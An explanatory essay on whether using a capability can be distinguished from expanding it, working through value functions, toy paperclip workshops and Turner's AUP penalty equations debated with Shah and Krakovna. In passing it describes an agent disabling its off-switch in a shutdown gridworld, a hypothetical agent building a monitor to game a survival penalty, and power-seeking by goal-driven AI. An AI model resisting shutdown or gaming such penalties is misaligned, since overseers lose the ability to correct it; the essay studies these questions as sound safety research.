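# Is There a Principled Line Between Exercising a Capability and Expanding It?

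## Planning agents, value and the workshop examples

Exercising a capability means using the ability one already has to bring about what one wants, while expanding it means acting so that one can bring about more later than one otherwise could have. People usually rely on this difference without much trouble. If a factory owner tells the manager to make as many paperclips as possible this month without enlarging the factory, the manager will have a fair idea that this means running the existing machines and not buying new ones. It is less clear whether anyone can state the difference exactly enough for an agent that plans ahead and takes its orders literally. Alex Turner, who used the factory example in 2020, proposed that an AI system should pursue its goal without becoming more able to pursue it. Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, replied that the two differ only in immediate reward.

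The wish for such an order came from a worry about AI systems with harmless-looking goals. Omohundro (2007), in *The Basic AI Drives*, argued that sufficiently advanced goal-seeking systems of any design will tend to improve themselves unless their designers counteract the tendency. The systems need not want power for its own sake, since almost any goal is easier to reach with more money or more machines. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, recall an example from Marvin Minsky, a pioneer of AI research. An agent asked to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a statement about the distribution of prime numbers, might rationally turn the planet and everyone on it into computing equipment.

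Some researchers, including Yann LeCun and Anthony Zador, have suspected that the worry comes from reading human instincts into machines. Turner and colleagues addressed the disagreement by proving that in environments with certain symmetries, which often arise where an agent can be shut down, keeping a range of options open is optimal for most goals. They made no claim about when real systems might behave this way, and Thorstad, in *What power seeking theorems do not show*, questions how much such theorems bear on the chance that AI will soon endanger humanity. The case for the manager's order rests on a narrower point. If agents gain power to serve their goals, an order to serve the goal without gaining power would remove the motive, provided the order has a definite meaning.

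### States, actions and rewards

The usual model of a planning agent is the Markov decision process (MDP). *Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) defines it as a list of five items, ⟨S, A, T, R, γ⟩. S is the set of states the world can be in, and A is the set of actions the agent can take. T gives the probability of each next state after the agent takes a given action in a given state. R(s,a) is the reward for taking action a in state s, a number that measures how well the step served the goal. The discount factor, γ, is a number between 0 and 1 by which a reward is multiplied for each step of delay.

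A state has to hold everything about the past that matters for the future. Farahmand (2025), in *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning*, gives the example of a robot with a camera. A single image shows where an object is but not whether it is coming closer, so the image alone is not a state. Whoever sets the task also sets the reward. In another of Farahmand's examples, a robot in a car factory receives a reward of 1 whenever it completes a car to specification and 0 otherwise.

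The agent tries to make the expected value of this sum as large as possible:

R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + …

With γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 is worth 1 now, 0.9 at the next step and about 0.35 after ten steps. Farahmand compares discounting to inflation, where a yearly rate i gives a discount factor of 1/(1 + i), so a factor of 0.9 corresponds to inflation of about 11 percent per step. Because the terms shrink by a constant factor, even an endless stream of equal rewards has a finite total. A reward of 1 at every step forever adds up to 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10.

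A policy is a rule for picking an action in each state. An agent that knows T and R can plan, which here means working out the best policy before it acts. Otherwise, it has to learn from experience. Discounted problems that never end always have a best policy that depends only on the current state, so a planner can ignore the time and how it reached that state without doing any worse.

### Value as ability

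The optimal value of a state, V*(s), is the greatest total discounted reward an agent can expect from state s onward. Turner and colleagues call it attainable utility in *Conservative Agency*. It measures what the agent could get by acting as well as possible from now on, whatever it actually does, so an idle agent and an industrious one in the same state have the same V*. One can therefore read V* as the agent's ability to achieve the goal that R describes. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* treats it this way, then averages over many goals to obtain a general measure, POWER.

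The action value, Q*(s,a), is the discounted reward expected from taking action a in state s and acting optimally afterwards. Daniel Filan, the host of AXRP, a podcast on AI safety research, explains it in plain words as a score for a first move: how far the goal is still within reach once the agent has made it. The two quantities fit together closely. Take the first reward out of the discounted sum, and what remains is another discounted sum that starts one step later:

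R₁ + γ(R₂ + γR₃ + …)

If the agent acts optimally from the second step on, the expected value of the bracket is V* of the state it has reached. Write s′ for that next state and E for the average over the states that might come next, and the result is

Q*(s,a) = R(s,a) + γE[V*(s′)].

V*(s) is then simply the largest Q*(s,a) among the actions available in s.

This identity divides the value of an act into two parts. R(s,a) is the immediate reward, and γE[V*(s′)] is the agent's expected ability after the act, discounted by one step. The plus sign between them is a natural first place to look for a line between using ability and gaining it.

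A gain or loss also has to be measured against a baseline. *Conservative Agency* assumes that the agent has a no-op action, ∅, which does nothing. In the AXRP interview, Turner justified using inaction as the baseline by saying that an agent that does nothing generally stays able to do the right thing later, and that if it doesn't, the loss isn't its fault. He also acknowledged that some environments have no such action. For example, an agent that moves down a branching tree and can never stop must close off some branches at every step, so none of its moves counts as doing nothing. Where a no-op does exist, Q*(s,∅) is the value of doing nothing for one step and then acting optimally. The value of doing nothing forever can be far lower.

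### Workshop A: clips or machines

A small workshop example expresses the manager's order in numbers. The workshop's state is a single number, its capacity k, which starts at 1. The agent chooses one of three actions at each step.

| Action | Clips now | Capacity afterwards |
|---|---:|---:|
| make | k | k |
| build | 0 | k + 1 |
| wait (the no-op) | 0 | k |

Each clip gives a reward of 1, and γ is 0.9. Machines never wear out, and the workshop has room for any number of them. Each action leads to one known next state, so the identity doesn't need the average E.

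An agent with capacity k that never builds makes k clips at every step. One clip per step forever is worth 10, so the agent's plan is worth 10k, which is 10 at the starting capacity of 1.

If the agent instead builds one machine and then makes clips forever, it makes none in the first step and k + 1 per step after that. This stream is worth 10(k + 1) when it begins and 0.9 × 10(k + 1) = 9k + 9 one step earlier. Building is therefore better when 9k + 9 is greater than 10k, that is, when k is below 9. At k = 9 both plans are worth 90, and above that the delay loses more value than another machine adds. For any discount factor γ, the threshold is γ/(1 − γ), so a more patient agent with γ = 0.99 would keep building until its capacity reached 99.

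With γ = 0.9, then, a planner that starts at k = 1 builds eight times in a row and makes nine clips at every step from then on. It has no reason to stop for a few clips along the way. Making leaves k where it was, so if building was the better choice before the clips, it is still the better choice after them. Each capacity below 9 is accordingly worth 0.9 times the next one up, and counting back from V*(9) = 90 gives

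V*(k) = 0.9^(9−k) × 90, for k from 1 to 9.

This is 0.9⁷ × 90 = 0.4783 × 90 = 43.05 at k = 2 and 0.9⁸ × 90 = 0.4305 × 90 = 38.74 at k = 1. The full set of values is below.

| Capacity k | Make for ever (10k) | Build once, then make for ever (9k + 9) | V*(k) |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 10 | 18 | 38.74 |
| 2 | 20 | 27 | 43.05 |
| 3 | 30 | 36 | 47.83 |
| 4 | 40 | 45 | 53.14 |
| 5 | 50 | 54 | 59.05 |
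| 6 | 60 | 63 | 65.61 |
| 7 | 70 | 72 | 72.90 |
| 8 | 80 | 81 | 81.00 |
| 9 | 90 | 90 | 90.00 |
| 10 | 100 | 99 | 100.00 |

The best plan is worth nearly four times as much as never building, although the workshop produces nothing for the first eight steps. At the end of the ninth step, the builder has nine clips, the same number as an agent that has made one clip per step from the start. After the tenth step, the builder has 18 clips, compared with the other agent's 10.

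Applied to the first decision, at k = 1, the identity for Q* gives these figures:

| Action at k = 1 | Reward now | Next capacity | 0.9 × V*(next capacity) | Q* |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| make | 1 | 1 | 34.87 | 35.87 |
| build | 0 | 2 | 38.74 | 38.74 |
| wait | 0 | 1 | 34.87 | 34.87 |

The figure for "make" is 35.87, well above the 10 for making clips for ever, because Q* assumes that the agent makes one clip now and then acts optimally, which means starting to build at the next step. The clip adds 1, but delaying the whole run of building by one step lowers the value of that run by 3.87. The agent is therefore 2.87 worse off than if it had started building straight away.

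### Workshop B: wire before clips

Workshop B has no machines to add. The agent bends clips by hand and needs one piece of wire for each. It can hold only one piece at a time, so the workshop has two states, with wire and without. "Fetch" brings a piece of wire and gives a reward of 0. "Bend" uses up the wire and gives a reward of 1. "Wait" is again the no-op, which gives a reward of 0 and leaves the state unchanged. The discount factor is still 0.9. The agent's capacity never changes, so however long it works, it can make at most one clip every two steps.

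The best plan is to fetch and bend in turn. An agent with wire gets 1 now and is without wire at the next step. An agent without wire gets nothing now and has wire at the next step. In symbols,

V*(wire) = 1 + 0.9 × V*(no wire)

V*(no wire) = 0.9 × V*(wire).

Substituting the second equation into the first gives V*(wire) = 1 + 0.81 × V*(wire), so V*(wire) = 1/0.19 = 5.26 and V*(no wire) = 0.9 × 5.26 = 4.74. Adding up the discounted clips directly gives the same value for V*(wire). An agent with wire finishes one clip now, another two steps later and so on, for a discounted total of 1 + 0.81 + 0.6561 + … = 5.26.

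| State | Action | Reward now | 0.9 × V*(next state) | Q* |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| no wire | fetch | 0 | 4.74 | 4.74 |
| no wire | wait | 0 | 4.26 | 4.26 |
| wire | bend | 1 | 4.26 | 5.26 |
| wire | wait | 0 | 4.74 | 4.74 |

An agent without wire has the same endless stream of clips ahead of it as an agent with wire, but one step later. This delay accounts for the whole difference of 0.53 between the two states.

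## The objection that using and gaining ability differ only in immediate reward

Turner's instruction to the agent was to "optimize the objective, without becoming more able to optimize the objective". His earlier paper, *Towards a New Impact Measure* (Turner, 2018), proposed penalizing an agent for changing how well it could achieve a wide range of goals, most of which it did not have. By 2020, he was writing a series of essays based on his catastrophic convergence conjecture, which holds that badly chosen goals tend to lead to catastrophe because the best way to pursue them involves gaining power. Turner reasoned that an agent gains power for its own purposes, so designers should limit the growth of its ability to achieve its own goal. The designers can be certain of that goal because they wrote it, so they could measure the gain without describing human values.

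Shah had doubts about the project well before this. In a comment on *Towards a New Impact Measure*, he wrote that he could not tell whether an agent under Turner's penalty could do anything useful. A penalty fixed at 1.01, whatever the agent did, would have met all but one of the requirements Turner listed for a good measure. Shah thought it would be hard to find a measure that did not depend on human values, ruled out every catastrophic plan, and still let the agent do some useful work. His 2020 objection grew out of this worry but concerned the meaning of the instruction itself.

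A reader had already raised nearly the same point while the series was still appearing. The reader asked whether an agent that can become better able to maximize its utility doesn't already have that ability, and whether Turner meant to reward only plans that pay off after a single action. Turner replied that he didn't quite mean that. He saw a big difference between an agent that can get a return of 10 from its current position and one that has taken over the planet and can be nearly sure of getting 100.

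V* does not separate these situations cleanly, though few people would dispute that they are different. In Workshop A, V*(1) is 38.74, and nearly three quarters of this comes from machines the agent has not built yet. Likewise, if an agent could take over the planet, its V* would include the value of the takeover before the agent began, reduced only for the delay and the chance of failure.

### Shah's argument

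The exchange with Shah began with a formula that measured power by the agent's own goal. Victoria Krakovna, another AI safety researcher, had objected to measuring power this way, and Shah spelled out an argument on her side. Turner asked whether he was rejecting the formula or the idea behind it. Shah replied that this depended on the idea. If the idea was to keep the agent's power low, it would probably work. If the idea was to tell the agent to optimize a reward without becoming more able to optimize that reward, he did not know what that meant. He wrote that he would have given the instruction a blank stare if he had not read Turner's essays.

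He then defined optimizing for X as acting over a period of time to make X as high as possible, and becoming more able to optimize for X as doing something that lets one's later actions push X higher than they otherwise would have. On these definitions, the two differ only in "actions that you can do for immediate reward". Shah had made the same argument in algebra against Turner's formula.

1. An agent optimizes for X when it acts over time so as to get as much X as it can.
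2. It becomes more able to optimize for X when it acts so that it can get more X later than it otherwise could have.
3. An act can help the agent get X only through the X it yields at once or through the X it puts within reach later.
4. An act that puts more X within reach later is, by premise 2, a case of becoming more able.
5. An agent that must not become more able can therefore have no reason to act, rather than do nothing, except the X it gets at once.

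Shah left premise 3 unstated, but it follows from the identity for Q*. Let s′ be the state after some act a, and s″ the state after doing nothing. Then the advantage of acting over doing nothing is

Q*(s,a) − Q*(s,∅) = [R(s,a) − R(s,∅)] + γ(E[V*(s′)] − E[V*(s″)]).

The difference in R is the agent's immediate gain, and the difference in V* is its gain in ability. A ban on gaining ability rules out every act with a positive difference in V*. Any remaining act that is better than doing nothing must be better because of its immediate reward.

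Shah wrote that the closest he could get to an interpretation was "be myopic / greedy". A greedy agent picks the act with the most reward at the next step and ignores later rewards. The argument here doesn't go quite that far, since an agent that must not gain ability could still avoid losing it. If two acts each made one clip, it could choose the one that doesn't wreck the bench. But it could never take a step that brings no immediate reward in order to get a reward later, and most work consists of such steps.

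### The wire in Workshop B

In Workshop A, Shah's definitions give the answer the factory manager would want. Making clips yields a reward and leaves capacity unchanged, so it counts as pure use. Building a machine yields no immediate reward but raises V* from 38.74 to 43.05, so it counts as becoming more able. An agent under the ban would never add a machine and would make one clip per step forever, for a discounted total of 10.

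The same definitions give the wrong result in Workshop B, which contains no machines. An agent without wire has a V* of 4.74. Fetching a piece raises its V* by 0.53 to 5.26, while waiting leaves it unchanged. Fetching therefore lets the agent get more clips later, in discounted terms, than waiting would, which is all that premise 2 requires. The reward for fetching is 0, so this later gain is its only benefit. The ban therefore forbids fetching, although nobody would think that picking up a piece of wire expands the workshop.

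Under this restriction, an agent that starts without wire never makes a clip. An agent that starts with wire bends it, collects a reward of 1 and then does nothing more, while an unrestricted agent would have obtained 5.26. A greedy agent does hardly better. Without wire, fetching and waiting both give a reward of 0 at the next step, so it fetches only if it happens to break the tie that way.

Workshop A avoids this problem only because its description treats making a clip as a single action. If a step in Workshop B were long enough for the agent to fetch a piece of wire and bend it, one action would produce a clip and leave the agent exactly as it was. Shah's definitions would then class the whole action as use, even though the agent's arm would make the same movements as before. Similarly, we could divide "make" in Workshop A into smaller movements until all but the last earned no reward.

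Another reader later put a similar case to Turner, in which an AI is rewarded for making paperclips but can only begin to move its arm towards some wire in the next step. The reader asked when anyone can achieve a realistic goal in one indivisible action. Turner replied that a planner adds up reward over many steps, so it can take a first step that earns no reward for the sake of what follows. This is true of an ordinary planner, but under the instruction the agent has to avoid the benefit that would justify the first step. Turner accepted much of the criticism. He agreed that his formula penalized the agent for moving towards its objective, which he called "weird".

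A designer could try to solve this by rewarding fetching as well, but would then have to know in advance which steps were useful. The same reader doubted that this could work for a cleverly designed new paperclip machine, since it would take many steps to build and the person giving the rewards might not see what it was for. Almost all the work towards a goal such as curing cancer consists of steps like these. An experiment doesn't cure anyone when a laboratory runs it, but it is valuable because of what the laboratory can do afterwards.

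### The factory and the three plans

Turner answered by imagining that he ordered Shah, as a factory manager, to make a lot of paperclips this month, on pain of being fired if he increased production capacity or upgraded the machines. A manager under this order would not have to behave greedily. He could foresee and prevent problems without raising capacity above its starting level. Turner considered this a natural concept that people could grasp whether or not any particular formula captured it.

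Preventing a breakdown is a good test because whether it counts as a gain depends on the baseline. Suppose, contrary to the usual rules of Workshop A, that its one machine will break for good at the end of this step unless the agent spends the step oiling it. Oiling keeps the capacity at 1, where V* is 38.74. Waiting lets the capacity fall to 0, and V* falls to 0.9 × 38.74 = 34.87 because the agent would then have to spend a step building a replacement. Shah's definition compares what the agent can do with what it otherwise could have done, so oiling counts as a gain of 3.87. Turner's order compares the factory with its condition at the start of the month, so oiling gains nothing. His reply therefore changed the baseline as well as the example.

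The new baseline helps, but not reliably. In Workshop B, an agent that begins the month with wire drops to 4.74 when it bends the piece and returns to 5.26 when it fetches another. It never rises above its starting level, so it can keep making clips indefinitely. But an agent that begins without wire exceeds its starting level with its first fetch and has to stop there. A month's output would therefore depend on whether the agent started with a piece of wire.

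Turner also asked Shah to compare three plans. The first is to make 10 paperclips a day. The second is to make 10 a day while also taking over the planet and controlling a paperclip conglomerate that could make millions a day but never does. The third is to take over the planet and make millions of paperclips a day.

An agent that only wanted clips would choose the millions of clips and have no use for an idle conglomerate. The example separates capacity from output, because the conglomerate's owner has taken over the planet but makes exactly as many clips a day as the modest workshop. Turner was surely right that people see at once which of the two has gained power, without counting clips.

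But Shah's definitions also count the takeover as becoming more able, so the two men agree on that example. They disagree about the modest plan. Making 10 clips a day means fetching wire every day, and each trip raises V* just as a small conquest would. The three plans show that some gains in ability are enormous and others trivial, but they don't provide a rule for the cases in between.

Shah wrote that the order made sense to him only because it named production capacity and machine upgrades, which he already had some grasp of. He was still unsure what it covered. He asked whether he could repair broken machines, and whether buying another factory counted as increasing capacity, since it would leave the existing machines untouched. He was also unsure about forcing the workers to stay longer, which would raise output with the same equipment, and about using propaganda to persuade other people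 to hand over paperclips, which would not change the factory. Another unclear case was switching to steel from a different source if he found that it led to fewer defective clips.

The last case is especially awkward for Turner. In the drawings he used to introduce the idea, a paperclip agent that avoids gaining power is supposed to "narrowly improve paperclip production efficiency" rather than build lots of factories, copy itself or do nothing. But a more efficient factory can make more clips from the same materials, so its ability to make clips has increased, and a manager who found that someone had tuned the machines might well consider them upgraded. Turner evidently meant to allow small improvements, but the instruction as he worded it does not allow them.

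Under V*, each of Shah's cases counts as a gain in ability, because each act would let the agent make more clips later than it otherwise could have. This answer is definite, but a manager could not use it to run a factory. The ordinary notion of an upgrade is more useful because it draws on what people know about factories: which machines were there at the start of the month, how long a normal shift lasts, and what the owner would regard as a repair. Accountants have rules for some of these cases, but those rules cannot be derived from a count of paperclips.

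Shah's final example had no factory. He asked what the instruction would mean if the goal were to cure cancer, where there is no stock of machines to hold fixed. Learning how tumours grow is part of that job, and it is also how a researcher gets better at it.

Turner did not have a full answer. He called the questions good and wrote that he still had intuitions that the idea had some merit. He wanted either to discuss those intuitions in a later post or to think more and, if he came to agree with Shah, explain why.

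### What V* leaves out

Turner's claim that the concept is natural came up again in another exchange with Shah about the same series. Turner acknowledged that no existing formula was perfect, but asked whether the problem would be solved if designers could reliably penalize an agent for whatever people intuitively see as a gain in power. Shah answered that one could ask the same about "be nice", "follow norms" or "do what I mean", which people also understand but nobody can yet specify in a form a planner can follow. He allowed that power might be easier than niceness to define without reference to human beings, but any such definition would still face his original objection. Turner later clarified that he had been defending only the concept, and that its correctness was only mild evidence that a formula would work for a superintelligent agent.

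Shah's objection succeeds against an instruction that relies only on the goal's value function, and the two workshops provide an exact demonstration. Suppose that each clip in Workshop A earned a reward of 0.1223 instead of 1. The agent would behave as before, since changing the unit of reward does not change which plan is best, but all the values would shrink in proportion. V*(1) would become 4.74 and V*(2) would become 5.26.

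Building the first machine now gives an immediate reward of 0 and raises V* from 4.74 to 5.26, and so does fetching a piece of wire. In both workshops, waiting gives a reward of 0 and leaves V* at 4.74. A rule based only on an act's immediate reward and on V* before and after the act must therefore treat the machine and the wire alike.

The match holds for other numbers too. When the best available act gives no immediate reward and leads to one known state, the identity for Q* reduces to V*(s) = γV*(s′). V* therefore grows by a factor of 1/γ, an increase of about 11 percent when γ is 0.9. Every unrewarded step toward a reward raises V* by this proportion, whether the agent is carrying wire across a room or building another machine. Making the instruction a matter of degree does not help, because a penalty proportional to this rise would be the same for both actions.

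The workshop descriptions contain more information than these figures. Bending uses up the wire, so two steps after a fetch the agent is back where it began, whereas a machine is still there after any number of clips. This difference explains why buying a machine enlarges a workshop and fetching wire does not, and Shah's argument does not prevent a designer from writing it into a rule. The argument also leaves open whether one could measure power by something other than the agent's own goal, the version of Turner's idea that Shah thought would probably work.

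About a year later, Turner used the image of a walker to explain what he had intended. The walker stands on land 1,050 feet above sea level and may explore only where the elevation is between 1,000 and 1,400 feet. Likewise, the agent should carry out its plans with roughly its current level of resources and face a serious penalty for gaining many more. He admitted that his equations did not fully express this and doubted that any simple formula would.

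The picture fits the wire example, since a band from 4.74 to 5.26 would let the agent in Workshop B keep fetching and bending indefinitely. But whoever sets the limits has to know how much V* varies during ordinary work, and so must already know which work is ordinary.

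## Penalties for becoming better able to reach one's own goal

Turner had written his instruction as a formula before Shah objected to the wording. He started from an older penalty, repaired it four times and numbered the versions 1 to 5. In every version, the agent plans to maximize the discounted total of its ordinary reward R(s,a) minus a penalty. The designers choose a number, λ (lambda), to set the penalty's strength.

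Equation 1 comes from attainable utility preservation (AUP), Turner's family of penalties on acts that change how well an agent could achieve certain given goals, usually not its own. With one such auxiliary goal, the penalty is

λ |Q*aux(s,a) − Q*aux(s,∅)| / Q*aux(s,∅).

Turner considered the goal of staying switched on, which gives a reward of 1 for every step the agent is active. It is a good stand-in for power, because hoarding resources, avoiding shutdown and taking over the world all help an agent survive. But he thought a very capable agent could get round a penalty on gaining ability at this goal. It might build a machine that monitors its behaviour and, whenever the agent tries to survive, limits its chances to what they were before. Its measured ability to survive would then stay the same while its ability to reach its real goal grew enormously.

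### Four repairs

Equation 2 replaces the auxiliary goal with the agent's own:

λ |Q*(s,a) − Q*(s,∅)| / Q*(s,∅).

Turner reasoned that an agent cannot become better able to get R while its ability to get R stays the same. He considered one possible exception, which is that the agent is maximizing R minus the penalty, so its ability to do that might increase greatly while V* stayed constant. He answered that the penalty only ever subtracts reward, so V* is an upper bound on what the penalized agent can collect. He added in a footnote that the agent's ability could still grow below that bound. In Workshop A it could grow a lot, because V* is 38.74 from the first step and an agent that never builds gets 10.

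Equation 2 penalizes reward itself, a fault he repaired next. Q* includes the immediate reward, so the agent is penalized for making a clip. With one machine in Workshop A, making a clip has a Q* of 35.87 and waiting has a Q* of 34.87, so the penalty for making the clip is 0.03λ. In Workshop B, the penalty for bending a clip is 0.11λ, the same as for building a machine in Workshop A.

To see what equation 3 changes, write G for an act's gain in ability compared with waiting:

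G = E[V*(s′)] − E[V*(s″)].

An act's whole advantage over waiting is the difference in immediate reward plus γG, and equation 2 penalizes all of it. Turner deleted the difference in immediate reward and kept only G:

λ |G| / Q*(s,∅).

Here the line between using ability and expanding it becomes part of a formula. The agent can now collect as much immediate reward as it likes without penalty, provided it leaves its future ability unchanged. If we set the divisor aside and apply a penalty of λ for each unit of G, Workshop A gives the result the factory manager would want. Making a clip carries no penalty, and building the first machine carries a penalty of 4.30λ. In Workshop B, however, fetching a piece of wire carries a penalty of 0.53λ, which is smaller than the penalty for the machine but still falls on ordinary work.

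Evan Hubinger, another AI safety researcher, pointed out that equation 3 is safe only if grabbing immediate reward is safe. An agent that could seize a million clips in a single step would incur no penalty, as long as seizing them left its later prospects unchanged.

Equation 4 changes the divisor. Turner thought that moving from 50 to 90 percent of the best possible result might take little more than being useful and sensibly careful, whereas moving from 90 to 99 percent would probably mean taking power away from people. The old divisor, Q*(s,∅), works against this, because it grows with the agent's power and so shrinks the penalty. He also worried that the gain might look tiny for a very capable agent. If its designers were going to shut it down in five minutes, waiting one step would hardly hurt its chances of preventing that, so preventing it at once would barely register as a gain. He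 therefore divided by what the agent loses by waiting one step:

λ |G| / [V*(s) − Q*(s,∅)].

If the divisor is zero, waiting is already optimal, and the agent simply waits.

The last repair was to stop penalizing losses of ability. Designers want the agent to be free to follow cautious plans, many of which leave it less able to obtain R, and they want it to be able to use up a one-off opportunity. Equation 5 accordingly counts only gains:

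λ max(G, 0) / [V*(s) − Q*(s,∅)].

Bending wire uses up the wire and lowers V* by 0.53. Equation 4 imposes a penalty of exactly λ for this, while equation 5 imposes none. The table gives the penalty for each productive act as a multiple of λ. Its last column uses λ max(G, 0), which is equation 5 without the divisor. Shah also examined this version, which has constant scaling.

| Act | Equation 2 | Equation 3 | Equation 4 | Equation 5 | Constant scaling |
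|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| A: make, at k = 1 | 0.03 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A: build, at k = 1 | 0.11 | 0.12 | 1.11 | 1.11 | 4.30 |
| B: fetch | 0.11 | 0.12 | 1.11 | 1.11 | 0.53 |
| B: bend | 0.11 | 0.11 | 1.00 | 0 | 0 |

Equation 5 improves on equation 2 by not penalizing making and bending. But all four of Turner's versions give building a machine the same penalty as fetching a piece of wire. Only constant scaling distinguishes the two, and only because a clip happens to earn the same reward in both workshops while the sums at stake are larger in Workshop A.

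The penalties match under equation 5 because Turner's new divisor cancels the size of the gain. When the best act earns no immediate reward, its whole advantage over waiting is γG, which is also the divisor. The penalty is then λG/(γG), or λ/γ, which is 1.11λ when γ is 0.9. It roughly reflects the share of the best available improvement that the agent takes in the form of future ability, and this share is as large for a trip to the wire rack as for a step towards a second factory.

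### Shah's two derivations

Shah reached a more sweeping version of this result in the comments on Turner's essay. He assumed that every act leads to one known state and that reward depends only on the state the agent is in, so that R(s,a) becomes R(s). He also assumed that some act is always better than waiting. Let s′ be the state after the best act and s″ the state after waiting. Then

V*(s) = R(s) + γV*(s′)

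Q*(s,∅) = R(s) + γV*(s″).

Subtracting the second line from the first gives γ[V*(s′) − V*(s″)], which is the denominator in equation 5. The numerator is λ[V*(s′) − V*(s″)], so the penalty is λ/γ at every optimal step, whatever the plan is for and whether or not anyone would say that it gains power.

When Shah added up these penalties, he left out the discount factor. His sum therefore grew without limit, and he concluded that the agent could never go over to the optimal policy for good, whatever its task. With the discounting restored, the total is finite:

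(λ/γ)(1 + γ + γ² + …) = λ/[γ(1 − γ)].

For γ = 0.9 this penalty is 11.1λ, and if λ is small enough, an agent will accept it and optimize as before. Shah's main point still holds after the correction, because an agent that follows its best plan incurs the same penalty whether it sweeps a floor or conquers a planet. He thought this made equation 5 less like a measure of power and more like satisficing or quantilization, two ways of stopping an agent from optimizing too hard.

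Shah's result looks harsher than the table, in which making and bending incur no penalty, because he defines reward differently. Turner's R(s,a) rewards the agent for an act, so the agent would lose that reward by waiting. Shah's R(s) rewards the agent for being in a state, whatever it does next. Acting and waiting therefore always give the same immediate reward, and everything an act achieves comes through the state it leads to, so Equation 3's exemption for immediate reward has no effect.

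We can rewrite Workshop A in this style. Suppose that "make" gives no immediate reward, and the agent is rewarded one step later for being in a workshop with fresh clips on the bench. With one machine, waiting now leads to a state worth 34.87, making to a state worth 35.87 and building to a state worth 38.74. Making therefore counts as a gain in ability of 1, and equation 5 gives it a penalty of 0.29λ. The penalty for building is still 1.11λ. With nine machines, where making clips is the best thing the agent can do, making them incurs the full 1.11λ penalty. Only the timing of the reward has changed; the machines, the clips and the agent's choices are the same. If a rule forbids an act under one description and allows it under the other, it isn't tracking a feature of the act itself.

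Shah also examined constant scaling, to check that the odd result did not come from Turner's divisor alone. This time he assumed that waiting leaves the state exactly as it is. If the agent never does anything worse than waiting, each step from one state to the next costs λ times the rise in V*. Write s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on for the states along the way. The discounted sum of the penalties can then be rearranged as

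−λV*(s₀) + λ[(1 − γ)/γ] × [γV*(s₁) + γ²V*(s₂) + …].

The first term is the same for every plan, so it cannot affect the choice among them. The rest is a tax that the agent pays at every later step in proportion to V* of the state it is in. With γ = 0.9 the rate is 0.11λ. An agent that stays at one machine in Workshop A pays 4.30λ per step under this reading, and an agent with two machines pays 4.78λ. The extra 0.48λ per step, for ever, has a discounted value of 4.30λ, which is the one-off price of the second machine in the table. (If Turner had multiplied V*(s′) by γ in the penalty, even this tax would have dropped out, by a theorem on moving reward in time.)

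The penalty thus increases in proportion to how good a state is for the agent's goal. An owner of idle factories would receive a large penalty, as Turner intended. So would a laboratory a week away from a cure for cancer, compared with one ten years away.

### The shutdown grid

Turner ran equation 5 on one small test. The agent moves around a grid and receives a reward of 1 for reaching a goal square. It will be switched off after two steps, before it can get there, unless it first disables its off-switch. The designers want it to leave the switch alone.

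Under equation 1, the agent disabled the switch and went on to the goal whenever λ was 1 or less. Reaching the goal earned a reward of 1 but a penalty of about λ, because it ended the level and with it the agent's ability to achieve any auxiliary goal. Disabling the switch added almost no penalty, because equation 1 compares disabling it now with waiting one step and disabling it then. Under equation 5, the agent resisted shutdown only when λ was 0.125 or less. It was not penalized for finishing the level, but it was penalized for the steps along the optimal path before the goal.

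So equation 5 stopped the agent with about an eighth of the penalty. But steps before the goal incur a penalty of λ/γ whatever their purpose, and an agent that respects the switch in this level cannot complete its task, so good behaviour here amounts to doing nothing. A formula that penalized all unrewarded work would therefore pass the test as easily as one that penalized power. Turner left open whether equation 5 would lead to the mild policies he wanted in richer environments.

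### Krakovna's criticisms and the choice of λ

Krakovna thought the own-goal version lost what was good about AUP. A penalty is needed because an agent's reward usually captures what people want poorly. Many random auxiliary goals are likely to cover some of the outcomes that matter to people, whereas the agent's own goal may cover none. Shah asked why limiting the AI's ability to pursue its goal should help people stay able to pursue their own, different goals. It would help if a single quantity, the AI's power, underlay both abilities. He did not really believe that it did, unless the penalty was so strong that the agent did nothing.

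Krakovna's second complaint was that equation 5 ignores losses and so cannot prevent side effects even in principle. Turner agreed that the equation was wrong for problems such as broken vases. But he was thinking of a superintelligent agent, and he argued that designers who cannot prevent power-seeking alone cannot prevent both power-seeking and smaller harms. Krakovna doubted that the two problems could be separated so neatly, since pandemics and accidental nuclear war can happen without anyone taking over the world. She imagined an AI whose job is to design new viruses in a laboratory. Equation 5 would penalize the AI for reading biology textbooks, which make it better at designing viruses, but not for letting a virus escape and kill most of life on Earth, if the escape did not increase the reward the AI could get.

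Krakovna also expected the task and the penalty to conflict directly, so that the agent would either do nothing or simply optimize, depending on λ. This happens in Workshop B. Under equation 5, each trip for wire incurs a penalty of 1.11λ and leads to a clip one step later, which is worth 0.9 at the time of the trip. The agent therefore works at full speed while λ is below 0.81 and stops altogether above it. In Workshop A, a larger λ instead makes the agent build fewer machines. One more machine adds 9 − k to the value of making clips for ever, so the agent builds as long as 9 − k is greater than 1.11λ.

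| λ | Equation 5: machines in A | Equation 5: fetches wire in B? | Constant scaling: machines in A | Constant scaling: fetches wire in B? |
|---:|---:|---|---:|---|
| 0.5 | 9 | yes | 6 | yes |
| 1 | 8 | no | 4 | yes |
| 1.75 | 8 | no | 2 | no |
| 4 | 5 | no | 1 | no |
| 7 | 2 | no | 1 | no |
| 8 | 1 | no | 1 | no |

The manager's order calls for an agent that keeps one machine in Workshop A and goes on fetching wire in Workshop B, but no value of λ produces both. Under equation 5, a penalty just too weak to stop the agent from fetching wire lets it build all eight extra machines, and the first of these becomes unattractive only at λ = 7.2. Constant scaling comes much closer. Just below λ = 1.71, the agent still fetches wire and adds one machine instead of eight. But it stops fetching wire when λ passes 1.71 and gives up the last extra machine only at 1.86, so it still gives them up in the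 wrong order.

Under equation 5, a designer could reverse the order by lowering the reward for clips in Workshop A. At a tenth of a unit per clip, the first machine becomes unattractive at λ = 0.72, and setting λ to 0.75 would give the right behaviour in both workshops. But then the difference in reward separates the workshops, and the penalty only implements a decision the designer has already made. With constant scaling, even this doesn't work, because V* shrinks along with the reward and both thresholds stay the same.

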